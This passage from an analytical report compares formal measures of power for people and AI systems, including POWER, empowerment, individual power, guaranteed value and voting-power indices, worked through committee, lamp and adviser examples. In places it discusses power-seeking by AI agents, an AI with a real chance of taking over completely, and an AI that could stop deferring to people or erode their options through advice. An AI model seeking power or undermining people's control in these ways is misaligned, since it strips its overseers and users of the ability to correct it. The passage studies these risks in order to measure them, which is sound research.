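Thorstad also objects to the swapping argument. An agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act under most rearrangements of those values is little evidence of what it will do. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if the values they place on helping and robbing were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to their options creates many more harmful rearrangements but doesn't make them any more dangerous.

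Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they suggest that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The usefulness of counting rearrangements therefore depends on how reliably training produces the intended goals, which the theorems do not model.

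These objections do little to weaken POWER as a measure of potential influence, because it can accurately measure what an agent could get even if the agent never tries to increase it. A third objection is more serious for measurement. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers could contain AI systems by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard its states as much the same, and then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want.

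With independent random rewards, an agent has a POWER of 0.99 in a Dreamland of 100 states, but only 0.91 in a room with ten states that matter to the outside world. A similar problem arises if every state includes a record of all the commands the agent has ever sent, even after its robot has broken down. The agent then has as many futures with a broken robot as with a working one, so both situations have the same POWER. POWER therefore depends on the outcome partition, just as empowerment does.

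### Which goals to average over

One could fix the Dreamland problem by giving similar states similar rewards. If all of Dreamland's states have the same reward, an agent there again has a POWER of 0.5. But POWER then depends on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and give an extreme case in which the distribution contains only a reward for being shut down, so the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

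One way to rely less on a chosen distribution over goals is to compare states across all the ways of rearranging which states get which rewards. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state ranks above the second in at least as many rearrangements as it ranks below it, whatever the starting distribution. The method can't compare states that don't meet this condition, and it ranks states without measuring how much they differ. It also counts every rearrangement equally, however strange the goals it describes.

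It seems right that a measure of a person's power should depend partly on goals. Being able to count sheep in a hundred different ways isn't much power, because hardly anyone would care which way they counted. But it is difficult to describe what people might want without deciding in advance how much power they have.

### Counting attainable goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) builds a measure around the goals a person could have. Heitzig and Potham wanted an AI system to protect and increase people's power without learning what each person actually wants, which is hard to infer and keeps changing. They revised the measure in 2026.

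Because a goal in their model is a set of states, a person either attains it or doesn't. How well someone can attain a goal is then essentially a probability, which is easier to compare between people than rewards on unrelated scales. In the 2026 version, a person's *capability* C(*s*, *g*) for goal *g* in state *s* is

- 1, if *s* already attains *g*;
- 0, if *s* is an end state that doesn't attain *g*;
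- otherwise, γ times the average of C(*s′*, *g*) over the possible next states *s′*.

The average uses the probabilities that would apply if the person were pursuing *g*, while the AI system followed its actual policy and other people pursued whatever goals they might have. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the chance of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. For example, if γ is 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81.

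A person's *individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*, *g*)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, whatever the exponent. Someone who can attain each of 16 goals half the time also has 3 bits if the exponent is 1, but only 2 bits if it is 2.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from seven axioms:

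- Only the attainability of goals matters, not their labels.
- Power rises when any goal becomes more attainable.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which one offers more power.
- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.
- Power rises when a more attainable goal gains capability at the expense of a less attainable one.
- Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations offers more power.
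- A person's powers in two independent parts of their life add up.

Apart from the choice of unit, only the formula above satisfies all seven axioms, and its exponent must be greater than 1. But the axioms for capability allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest.

They also prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice, each outcome is its own goal, and the exponent is 1.

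### The price of unreliability

On the committee, the natural goals are that the motion passes and that it fails. Suppose the exponent is 1, there is no discount, and the other members vote by coin toss. The AI system can then attain each goal with probability 15/16, so its individual power is log₂(15/16 + 15/16) = 0.91 bits. A person can attain each goal with probability 9/16, so their individual power is log₂(9/16 + 9/16) = 0.17 bits.

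Each score equals log₂(1 + ψ), where ψ is the member's chance of being pivotal. When ψ is small, the score is roughly proportional to ψ, whereas empowerment is roughly proportional to ψ². The AI system therefore has about five times as much individual power as a person and 59 times as much empowerment.

An exponent of 1 violates Heitzig and Potham's own axiom about shifting capability towards more attainable goals. They motivate this axiom by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two outcomes. Both choices are worth 1 bit with an exponent of 1, but the choice between coin tosses is worth 0 bits with an exponent of 2, which they favour.

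That seems reasonable. With an exponent of 2, the AI system's power on the committee is 0.81 bits and a person's is −0.66 bits. But the same exponent has an odd effect on people who have no influence. A member whose vote never counts has −1 bit if the committee decides every motion by coin toss, but 0 bits if it passes every motion regardless of the votes, because one of the two goals is then certain to be achieved. The member can't change anything in either case, so the extra bit only reflects how predictable the outcome is.

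Heitzig and Potham interpret the negative score as a case in which "nature" has all the power and the score of zero as a case in which nobody has any. An exponent of exactly 2 makes the scale symmetrical, running from −log₂ *k* to log₂ *k* when there are *k* possible outcomes. This suits an AI system's objective, since people can plan better in a predictable world. An exponent of 1 is better for measuring the difference an agent can make, because both powerless members then score zero.

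The 2026 version avoids negative scores by requiring every state, including the present one, to attain at least one goal. In the committee example, adding the goal that the vote has not happened yet would meet this requirement. With this goal and an exponent of 1, the scores rise to 1.52 bits for the AI system and 1.09 bits for a person, and their ratio falls from about 5 to 1.4, although everyone's votes count the same as before.

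Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list of goals can distort the results, since some goals have many more variations than others. Suppose one person can travel only to Paris and another only to Rome. If the list contains 15 districts of Paris but treats Rome as a single destination, the first person has 3.9 bits and the second has none. As one alternative, Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible state as a goal. This removes the need for a list, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

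### People who make mistakes

Individual power depends on how a person would actually behave when pursuing a goal, not on the best possible behaviour. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a menu of *k* options, each of which attains a different goal. A person who wants one of these goals picks the right option with probability

e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1),

where a larger β means a more reliable chooser. Suppose e^β is 21, so that the person is 21 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With an exponent of 2, their power first rises with the size of the menu and then falls:

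| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Power of a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.87 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 84% | 1.82 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 20 | 53% | 2.46 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 18% | 1.61 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.24 bits | 9.97 bits |

The best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 20 here. An AI system that maximized the person's empowerment would keep adding options, since empowerment doesn't account for mistakes. A measure that does account for them gives a low score to the remote control to the universe with unexplained buttons if its holder would rarely find the right button, even if they could work it out in principle.

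This result also depends partly on the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the same person's power keeps rising towards log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits, as options are added. Larger menus still make mistakes more common, but they lower the score only if the measure penalizes unreliability more than in proportion to the chance of failure.

Accounting for mistakes requires a model of how someone would pursue goals they may never have had. In the 2025 version, the modelled person acts partly from habit and may be wrong about what others will do. The person also assumes that the AI system will take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this last assumption to encourage the AI system to make binding commitments, not because it is realistic. The capability scores use the AI system's actual policy, but the assumption still affects them because it changes how the modelled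 person behaves. In 2026 they also warn that inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking". For example, an AI system whose model of people is too optimistic could credit them with power they would never manage to use.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect individual power to empowerment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They imagine an observer who watches what happens but doesn't know which of *N* equally likely goals the person is pursuing. *Goal revelation* is the number of bits that the sequence of states tells this observer, on average, about the goal. They prove that

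*B* ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment,

where *B* is a minimum that they calculate from individual power.

To obtain *B*, suppose that no sequence of events attains two goals at once. The observer can guess the goal by checking which one the person attained, and this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. A person who usually succeeds therefore leaves the observer with little uncertainty. Fano's inequality, a standard result about the uncertainty that remains after a guess, turns this into a number of bits. If *c* is the average success rate and is at least 1/*N*, then

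*B* = log₂ *N* − H(*c*) − (1 − *c*) log₂(*N* − 1),

where H(*c*) is the entropy of an event with probability *c*. With an exponent of 1 and no discount, *c* is 2^I/*N*, so *B* rises whenever individual power does.

The second inequality holds because the person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so the sequence of states can't contain more information about the goal than the actions convey to the world. The third holds because empowerment is the most information that any pattern of behaviour could convey, and pursuing goals is one such pattern.

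For the committee, all four quantities are equal, so *B* equals each member's empowerment. Individual power gives different numbers but ranks the members in the same order, and one can convert either measure exactly into the other. The large difference between their ratios is only a difference of scale. This match depends on the committee having two outcomes, both of which are goals.

### Controls that serve no goal

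Greater empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain more goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example that one can picture as a building with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person has one of four goals, each to enter a particular room, and three steps in which to act. An AI system controls whether the doors or the switches work.

If the AI system locks the doors and leaves the switches on, the person can flip any of the seven switches or wait at each step. That makes 8³ = 512 different sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. But the person can't enter any room, so every capability is zero and an observer learns nothing about which room they wanted.

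If the AI system opens the doors and disables the switches, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout. This leaves 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits of empowerment, but the person can attain every goal with certainty. Their individual power and the goal revelation are both 2 bits. An AI system that maximized the person's empowerment would lock the doors, and adding switches or steps can make this preference arbitrarily strong.

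This shows that empowerment can give the wrong answer if we already know that only the rooms matter. A defender of empowerment could reply that someone might care about the switches. Suppose every arrangement of rooms and switches at the end of the three steps were a goal. The person can produce 64 arrangements of the switches in three steps, so the switches would provide 6 bits of individual power. The doors would provide only log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, because they lead to five end states, one for each room and one for staying outside. Individual power would then also rank the switches above the doors. It ranks the doors higher in the original example because of the list of four goals.

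### Buttons that do the wrong thing

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and a button for each. Pressing a button produces the matching outcome 90% of the time and otherwise produces a failure that is the same for both buttons. An observer who sees the outcome learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

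If the wires are swapped, each button produces the other outcome, and a person who keeps pressing the button labeled with the outcome they want never gets it. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, because each outcome indicates exactly one goal. If the person has no other actions, their empowerment is also still 0.9 bits. The minimum calculated from individual power, however, falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

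Swapping the buttons hinders only a person who doesn't know about the swap. Someone who learned of it could press the other button and again succeed 90% of the time. Whether the swap has taken away their power or only their knowledge depends on whether they can find out about it. Individual power can account for both cases, but only if its model of the person correctly predicts whether they will find out.

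### How often the measures agree

Both examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person could choose among eight actions, and each of the five possible outcomes was a goal. The probabilities linking actions to outcomes were random, and the person always chose the action most likely to attain their goal.

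The inequalities held in every state. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the minimum *B* 0.274 bits. An observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of the uncertainty the observer could not resolve, about 1.69 bits came from chance in the outcomes and 0.14 bits from different goals leading the person to choose the same action.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and *B* did so in 41.8%. *B* rises with individual power, so the same state has the highest value of both. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these rates to a coin flip, but with 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only about 2% of the time. The disagreements were also usually small, and on average the state with the highest *B* ranked above about 96% of states on goal revelation.

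In these environments, every outcome was a goal and no controls were swapped, so neither cause of the earlier failures was present. Even so, the measures agreed less on the order of the states as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. They could disagree much more often in a real setting with many controls that serve no human purpose. The simulation is therefore some evidence that empowerment is a usable stand-in when people care about most of what they can affect, but not when they care about only a few things.

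### Power that depends on someone else's help

Individual power takes the other agents' policies as given, so it can be high because another agent is helping. Suppose the AI system asks one person on the committee how they will vote and then votes the same way. Together they have four votes, so that person can pass or block any motion. With an exponent of 1, that person's individual power is 1 bit, the most anyone can have over a decision with two outcomes. The AI system would still have 0.91 bits if it pursued its own goal, because it could stop following the person at the next vote.

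The person has one full bit of power as long as the arrangement lasts. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could account for this dependence by including in its model some chance that it will stop working or become corrupted. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI system votes the opposite way, the person's power falls to 0.87 bits. But someone has to estimate that chance, and it can't be worked out from the voting rule.

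## Influence as what an agent can guarantee, and the case for a partial ranking

When the AI system copies one person's vote, that person can pass or block any motion, but only while the copying lasts. One can avoid estimating how long that will be by assuming the copying might stop at any moment and counting only what the person could secure no matter what the other members did.

### The worst case

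The *guaranteed value* of an agent's position is the best result it can be sure of. For an agent in state *s* whose goals give it the utility function *u*, it is

W(*s*, *u*) = max over π of min over σ of V(*s*, *u*, π, σ),

where π is the agent's own policy, σ stands for the policies of all the other agents, and V is how well the agent then does. The agent chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. If the goal is something it either attains or doesn't, W is the chance of success that nobody can take away.

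The AI system on the committee has the best chance of passing a motion if it votes yes, but the motion still fails if all four people vote no, so its guaranteed chance of passing a motion is zero. Its guaranteed chance of blocking one is also zero, because the four people can pass a motion without it. Both guarantees are zero even though the AI system is pivotal in 14 of 16 cases. They are also zero for each person, including the one whose vote the AI system copies.

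### Power that nobody uses

Political philosophers have given the best-known reason for counting what others could do to someone even if they probably won't. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines freedom as *non-domination*. Another agent dominates a person's choice if it can interfere more or less at will, for example by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker say anything. The worker speaks without interference, but only with the employer's permission, so on Pettit's view the worker is not free in that choice.

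The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. A measure based on how often he is likely to get his way would show his power growing. Pettit and other "republicans", who take their idea of freedom from the political thought of ancient Rome, say that his freedom grows only if something weakens the master's authority over him, such as a change in the law.

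Critics including Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that non-domination is just an obscure name for being reliably left alone. They see nothing to worry about if interference is unlikely enough. Pettit answers that a kinder master also makes interference less likely, but the slave is still under the master's power.

A worker whose employer tolerates political speech may be as likely to speak without penalty as a colleague whose contract protects it. Measures based on probabilities would then score the two the same, but measures based on guarantees would score the colleague higher, because only the colleague is guaranteed not to be penalized. The guarantee matters most to someone who doubts that the employer's tolerance will last.

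### What groups can force

Game theorists describe guarantees with an *effectivity function*, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced in 1982 to study voting in committees. For each group *C*, it lists the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A set *X* is on the list if the members of *C* have some combination of actions that puts the outcome in *X* whatever everyone else does.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sorts groups by whether they can force a proposition, its opposite, both or neither. A group that can force both has *full control*, and a group that can force neither has *full inability*. This separates a voter who can neither pass nor block a bill from one who can't pass it but has a veto. On the committee, the groups can force the following results:

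| Group | Quota of four | Quota of five |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Neither | Failure only |
| One or two people | Neither | Neither |
| Three people | Neither | Failure only |
| All four people | Both | Failure only |
| The AI system and one person | Both | Failure only |
| The AI system and two people | Both | Both |

With a quota of four, any split of the committee into two sides gives one side full control and the other none. *Power in Game Forms* (Miller, 2007) calls such power relations "maximally strong". Raising the quota to five makes the AI system pivotal less often, but it favours the system if influence is judged by what each group can force.

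An agent may be able to force a result without having any influence over it. If the committee passes every motion regardless of the votes, each member can "guarantee" that a motion passes. This is luck in Brian Barry's sense. To exclude it, a measure must also require that the agent could have acted in a way that allowed a different result.

Effectivity functions also don't measure partial guarantees. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. Neither player can force a match or a mismatch, so both have full inability. But a player who tosses the coin has an even chance of a match whatever the other does, so the player's guaranteed value for a match is 1/2. On the committee, tossing a coin doesn't help, because voting yes is always the best way to support a motion.

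### Which worst cases to count

A worst-case measure does not depend on how likely the worst case is. If the four people vote by coin toss, a motion that the AI system supports fails only one time in 16, but its guaranteed chance of passing is the same as if the people always opposed it.

The result is that very different agents can have the same score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) works through the early European Council of Ministers, where a proposal needed 12 of 17 votes. No country could rule out any outcome alone, so France, with four votes, could guarantee no more than Luxembourg, whose one vote never mattered. The difference appears only when one looks at groups. France and Germany together could block a proposal, because the other countries had only nine votes, whereas adding Luxembourg to a group never let it force anything new.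 (Luxembourg did count for acts that the European Commission had not proposed. These also needed the support of at least four countries, and it could be the fourth.)

The full list of what every group of members can force contains all the information about the voting rule that Penrose's measure uses. Penrose turns the list into one number per member by treating every pattern of votes as equally likely. Someone who rejects that assumption can still use the list, but it doesn't give them a single number for France's influence.

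In a whole society, the worst case is that everybody else combines against one person, who could then guarantee almost nothing. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) uses this possibility to argue, against Pettit, that nobody can be free from domination. It argues that the people must have the power to resist the government to be free from domination by it, but that this power would also let them dominate any individual.

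Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, answer by limiting which threats count. On their view, a group is able to do something only if its members would coordinate whenever each cared enough about the goal. The four people on the committee pass this test because, if they all want a motion, each only has to vote yes. Most collections of strangers fail it. For example, the customers in a restaurant could in theory join forces to keep someone out, but the usual obstacles to collective action stand in the way.

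Ingham and Lovett also allow some possible motives to be ignored. A person's housemates could hold them captive despite facing a long prison sentence, but only a deranged housemate would want to, so the law constrains the housemates well enough. Pettit likewise asks for adequate rather than absolute security, which people have if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

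These limits make guarantees usable, but they bring back some of the judgement about other agents that assuming the worst case was meant to avoid. Improbability alone can't justify ignoring a threat, since cruelty from a kind master is improbable too. If an AI system has always deferred to people, whether those people can guarantee anything may depend on whether the possibility that it stops deferring counts, and people who disagree about the system will disagree about that.

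### Ranking without a score

Guaranteed value gives a separate number for each goal, and one position may be better than another for some goals and worse for others. Reducing an agent's power over many goals to one number requires deciding how much each goal counts. The alternative is to rank two positions only when one is at least as good as the other for every goal.

This is the *dominance order*. One position has at least as much power as another if an agent in it can reach every future that it could reach from the other. It has more power if it can also reach some future that the other can't. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a future by how much of the agent's time, with later time counting for less, goes to each combination of state and action. If F(*x*) is the set of such futures that an agent can bring about from state *x*, then

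F(*x*) ⊇ F(*y*) exactly when V*(*x*, *u*) ≥ V*(*y*, *u*) for every utility function *u*,

where V* is the best value the agent can achieve.

In one direction, if every future available from *y* is also available from *x*, an agent at *x* can do at least as well as it would have from *y*, whatever its utility function. For the other direction, suppose some future is available from *y* but not from *x*. Agents can randomize between policies, so the futures available from *x* form a solid shape without dents or holes. A flat surface can separate the missing future from that shape, and some utility function rates everything on the missing future's side above everything on the other side. An agent with that utility function does better from *y*.

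Suppose one position lets an agent choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, and another lets it choose between *b*, *c* and *d*. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first position and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the second. But an agent that values only *a* would prefer the first, and one that values only *c* would prefer the second. Neither set of outcomes contains the other, so the dominance order does not rank the two positions. If the second position also offered *a*, it would rank higher, and no agent would prefer the first, whatever its goal.

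The order does rank the committee's members if the others vote by coin toss. The AI system can set a motion's chance of passing anywhere from 1/16 to 15/16 by voting no, voting yes or randomizing. A person can set it only between 7/16 and 9/16. The person's range lies inside the AI system's, so the AI system's position is better for any goal that concerns the result.

It is harder to say whether the AI system has more power under a quota of four or five. With a quota of five, its range runs from 0 to 11/16, and neither this range nor the one for a quota of four contains the other. An AI system that mostly wants to stop motions is better off with a quota of five, because it can make sure that they fail, and one that wants to pass them is better off with a quota of four. The system has more power under a quota of four when measured by its chance of being pivotal, and under a quota of five when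 measured by what it can guarantee. The dominance order ranks neither quota above the other, because the answer depends on the system's goal.

Oberman treats measures such as empowerment and POWER as different ways of turning a set of futures into a number. Any such measure that never falls when futures are added respects the dominance order, so these measures can contradict one another only on pairs that the order leaves unranked. Measures that allow for mistakes are an exception because they can fall when options are added. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the unreliable chooser had less individual power with 100 options than with 20, although the larger menu could include everything on the smaller one. The dominance order depends on the assumption that extra options do no harm, which is true only for an agent who can choose reliably among them.

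### Why a complete ranking is out of reach

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the limits of such rankings in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He wants to predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose, so a useful ranking should put one position above another only if such an agent is more likely to choose the first.

Ranking by inclusion meets this test and covers some important cases. An agent that survives could still choose to do nothing, so, with some idealization, it can reach the one future it would have had if destroyed, along with many others. Free information doesn't remove any options either, because the agent can ignore it. But most real choices close some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney expects that inclusion will rarely if ever rank them exactly.

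Turner and colleagues extend the ranking by counting relabelled copies, which puts {*b*, *c*, *d*} above {*a*, *b*}. The extended ranking is useful for prediction, but a person who wants *a* can get it only from {*a*, *b*}.

Even relabelling leaves gaps, as Tarsney proves with an example that works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. Take four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other position, it can favour any one of them, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each. The standard measures disagree about these positions:

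| | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an agent that is happy with any outcome but one | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Value to an agent that is happy with only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| POWER, with independent rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The more common choice depends on whether most agents are easy to please, and so choose to rule out the bad outcome, or hard to please, and so choose to favour the good one. We cannot infer which kind an agent is from our ignorance of which outcomes it prefers, so no complete ranking can predict the likelier choice in every case. Tarsney also considers scoring a position by the highest probability the agent could give each possible set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. The two positions tie at 0.65 on this score, although each kind of agent clearly prefers one of them.

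The theorem shows that some pairs are unranked, but not how common they are. Absolute power is an important exception. It ranks above every other position, because an agent that could bring about any outcome for certain would have every option the other positions offer. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. The ranking is therefore most informative about an AI system with a real chance of taking over completely, and least informative about one that has to compete and compromise as people do.

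Many questions about influence compare two sets of options that each include something the other lacks, and the dominance order doesn't rank such sets. Oberman, for example, compares a wealthy person who can't leave the house with a poor person who can travel. The order doesn't rank either as more powerful. A new AI service will similarly open some options for its users and close others, so we can't use the order to determine whether it has empowered them overall.

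A defender of the partial ranking can say that there is no answer until someone specifies which goals matter. Narrowing the list of goals makes more pairs of positions comparable. If nobody cares about *a*, the position that offers {*b*, *c*, *d*} is at least as good for everyone as the one that offers {*a*, *b*}. But choosing which goals to leave out raises the same difficulty as choosing which goals to average over.

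### A person and an AI adviser

Oberman combines guarantees with a partial ranking to study an AI system that can act only by giving a person advice. A measure of power for this setting should meet four conditions:

- It does not depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- It measures the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes already are.
- The adviser's power is zero if its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly if the person follows all of them.
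- It can yield a single number for how much the person has lost since the start.

POWER fails the first two conditions. Oberman rejects empowerment because people can't tell from a loss in bits how much less they can get of what they want. The dominance order can't meet the fourth condition, which requires a single number.

Oberman solves this by defining power differently for the person and the adviser. The person's power is the collection of values they can guarantee, one for each possible goal, whatever messages the adviser sends. One situation gives the person more power than another only if no guarantee is lower and at least one is higher. To get a single number, Oberman uses the guarantee for the goal the person had at the start. The adviser's power is how far it could move events from the course they would take if the person acted alone. Oberman measures this distance by *total variation*,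 the largest difference in any event's probability between the two courses.

Suppose someone chooses every day between a hard task that they value and an easy one that they don't. They would always choose the hard task on their own, but they follow the adviser's recommendation 30% of the time. If the adviser always recommended the easy task, they would still do the hard one 70% of the time, so their guarantee is 0.7 and the adviser's power is 0.3. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person does it every day, but both numbers stay the same. Oberman writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee," which is Pettit's point about the indulgent employer.

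The case for scoring the person and the adviser differently is that people want to know what the person can still secure, but how much the adviser could change, and the adviser's ability to do harm should count in full. If the adviser were scored by the results it could obtain, it would get credit for things the person would have achieved anyway. A score for the person based on changes in the course of events would miss advice that changes nothing today but removes later options. The adviser's score also follows a classic definition by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who measured people's power over someone else by how far they could change what that person would have done.

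This suits a safety assessment, but it makes the two scores hard to compare. One measures value to the person and the other a change in probabilities, so they match neatly only in simple examples like the two tasks. Oberman acknowledges that total variation treats a trivial change and a catastrophic one alike if they are equally probable. What the person would do alone can also change over time, because people who rely on advice may lose the skill to manage without it.

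The single number also doesn't fully meet Oberman's own conditions. It avoids a distribution over goals only because it takes the person's actual goal as known. It can also count luck as influence, since someone who would get what they want whatever anyone did has a high guaranteed value but no influence. The full family of guarantees avoids both problems but leaves many situations unranked.

The partial ranking still settles some comparisons. Oberman proves that, if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, relying more on its advice never raises any of the person's guarantees and can lower them. The result holds regardless of what the person wants or how well-meaning the adviser is, but it covers only what the person can guarantee without using the content of the advice to improve their own plans.

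## Whether influence divides into a human share and an AI share

A claim such as "humans hold 70% of the influence" requires measuring people and AI systems on one scale, adding up each side and dividing by the total. Oberman's scores for a person and an adviser can't be added, because they measure different things. Power indices look more promising, since they apply the same measure to every voter. The normalized Banzhaf index, which divides each member's chance of being pivotal by the sum of all members' chances, gives the AI system on the committee 64% and the four people together 36%.

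### Who counts as one agent

These figures treat the people as four separate agents. If they always vote the same way, they decide every motion and the AI system is never pivotal. Smaller groups give results in between:

| People who always vote together | AI system's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% |
| Two | 50% | 50% |
| Three | 33% | 67% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

The votes and the quota are the same in every row.

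One could insist on counting individuals, since people are separate agents even when they agree, but it is harder to say what an individual AI is. Suppose the AI system is three copies of one model with one vote each. If the copies count as separate voters, all seven members are alike and the copies' share is 3/7, or 43%. If the copies always vote the same way, they act as a single member with three votes, and their share is 64%.

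In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) study voters who cheat by splitting their votes between several identities. They prove that splitting into two identities can at most double a voter's share of power, as measured by the Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index. It can also shrink that share, by a factor that may grow in proportion to the number of voters. They also say that such splits are virtually impossible to detect in open, anonymous settings such as the internet.

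Adding up individuals' scores doesn't give a group's influence either. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, point out that several voters can be pivotal at once, so the sum of their chances of being pivotal is not the probability of anything. On the committee, each person has a 12.5% chance of being pivotal, and the four chances add up to 50%. But at least one person is pivotal in only 10 of the 32 voting patterns, or 31%. If the people could change their votes together, they could reverse the result every time.

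A group's influence also doesn't show how much each member has, because that depends on how the group decides its vote. If the four people vote yes as a bloc whenever at least three of them want to, each one decides the result in three of the eight ways the other three can vote, so each person's chance of being pivotal rises from 0.125 to 0.375. If one person gives the orders instead, that person has a power of 1 and the other three have none, although "the people" still hold 100% as a group.

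Leech and Leech, in *Voting power and voting blocs*, use the power of individual members to study blocs in a body of 100 voters. They reject dividing a bloc's Shapley–Shubik index by its number of members. That method would give each person 25% here, whatever the internal rule.

### Influence that exists only in combination

In a simple example, a person and an AI system each set one of a staircase lamp's two switches at the same moment. The lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions, a relation logicians call *exclusive-or*. Flipping either switch alone therefore turns the lamp on or off.

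The person and the AI system are both always pivotal, because flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. But if the AI system sets its switch by tossing a coin, the lamp has an even chance of being on whatever the person does. The person's empowerment, the most information their action could carry about the outcome, is therefore zero. The AI system's empowerment is also zero if the person tosses a coin. Together they can choose whether the lamp is on, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit.

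*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calculates each agent's empowerment in this way, treating the agent's own actions as the signal and everyone else's as noise. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues instead use *joint empowerment*, the most information that all the agents' actions together could carry about the next state. It is at least as large as any one agent's own empowerment. For the lamp, joint empowerment is 1 bit, and no part of it can be credited to either side alone. If each side's influence is instead measured with the other's switch known, each has 1 bit, and the scores add up to 2 bits, twice the joint empowerment.

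The committee shows a milder version of the same problem. Its joint empowerment is 1 bit, since the members together can pass or block any motion. The members' individual scores add up to 0.71 bits if each member treats the other votes as coin tosses, and to 1.375 bits if each member knows the other votes.

The *Shapley value*, which extends the Shapley–Shubik index beyond voting, imposes a division whose shares do add up to the total. Each agent's share is the average amount that agent adds to what the group can do when agents join in random order. In the lamp example, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds one full bit, so each side gets half a bit.

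This deals with the interaction by convention, but the shares still depend on how agents are grouped. Suppose two people and an AI system each set one of the lamp's three switches. Each agent gets a third of the influence, so the people together get 67%. If the two people count as one agent, they get 50%.

### Who moves last

The equal split also assumes that both sides act at the same time. If the person sets their switch first and the AI system can see it, the AI system can decide whether the lamp is on or off, and the reverse is true if the AI system goes first. The order of moves therefore determines which side controls the whole bit, even though the wiring is the same.

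The closed-loop empowerment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* takes account of the order in which the person and the AI system act, and averages over whatever the AI system does at the same moment as the person. A person who sees how the AI system has set its switch before acting has 1 bit of empowerment, but a person who must act while the AI system sets its switch by coin toss has none.

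When both act at once, the person's score also depends on how predictable the AI system is. If the AI system leaves its switch up nine times in ten, the person has 0.53 bits. If it always leaves its switch up, the person has 1 bit. The AI system could still reduce this to zero at any time by setting its switch with a coin toss. Its own empowerment is zero as long as the person's choice is random, so its score doesn't reflect its ability to remove the person's control.

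Moving last gives an agent little influence if earlier moves have already removed the alternatives. For example, a manager who decides whether to approve each recommendation from an AI system formally has the final say, but can only accept or reject what the system proposes.

### Totals that change

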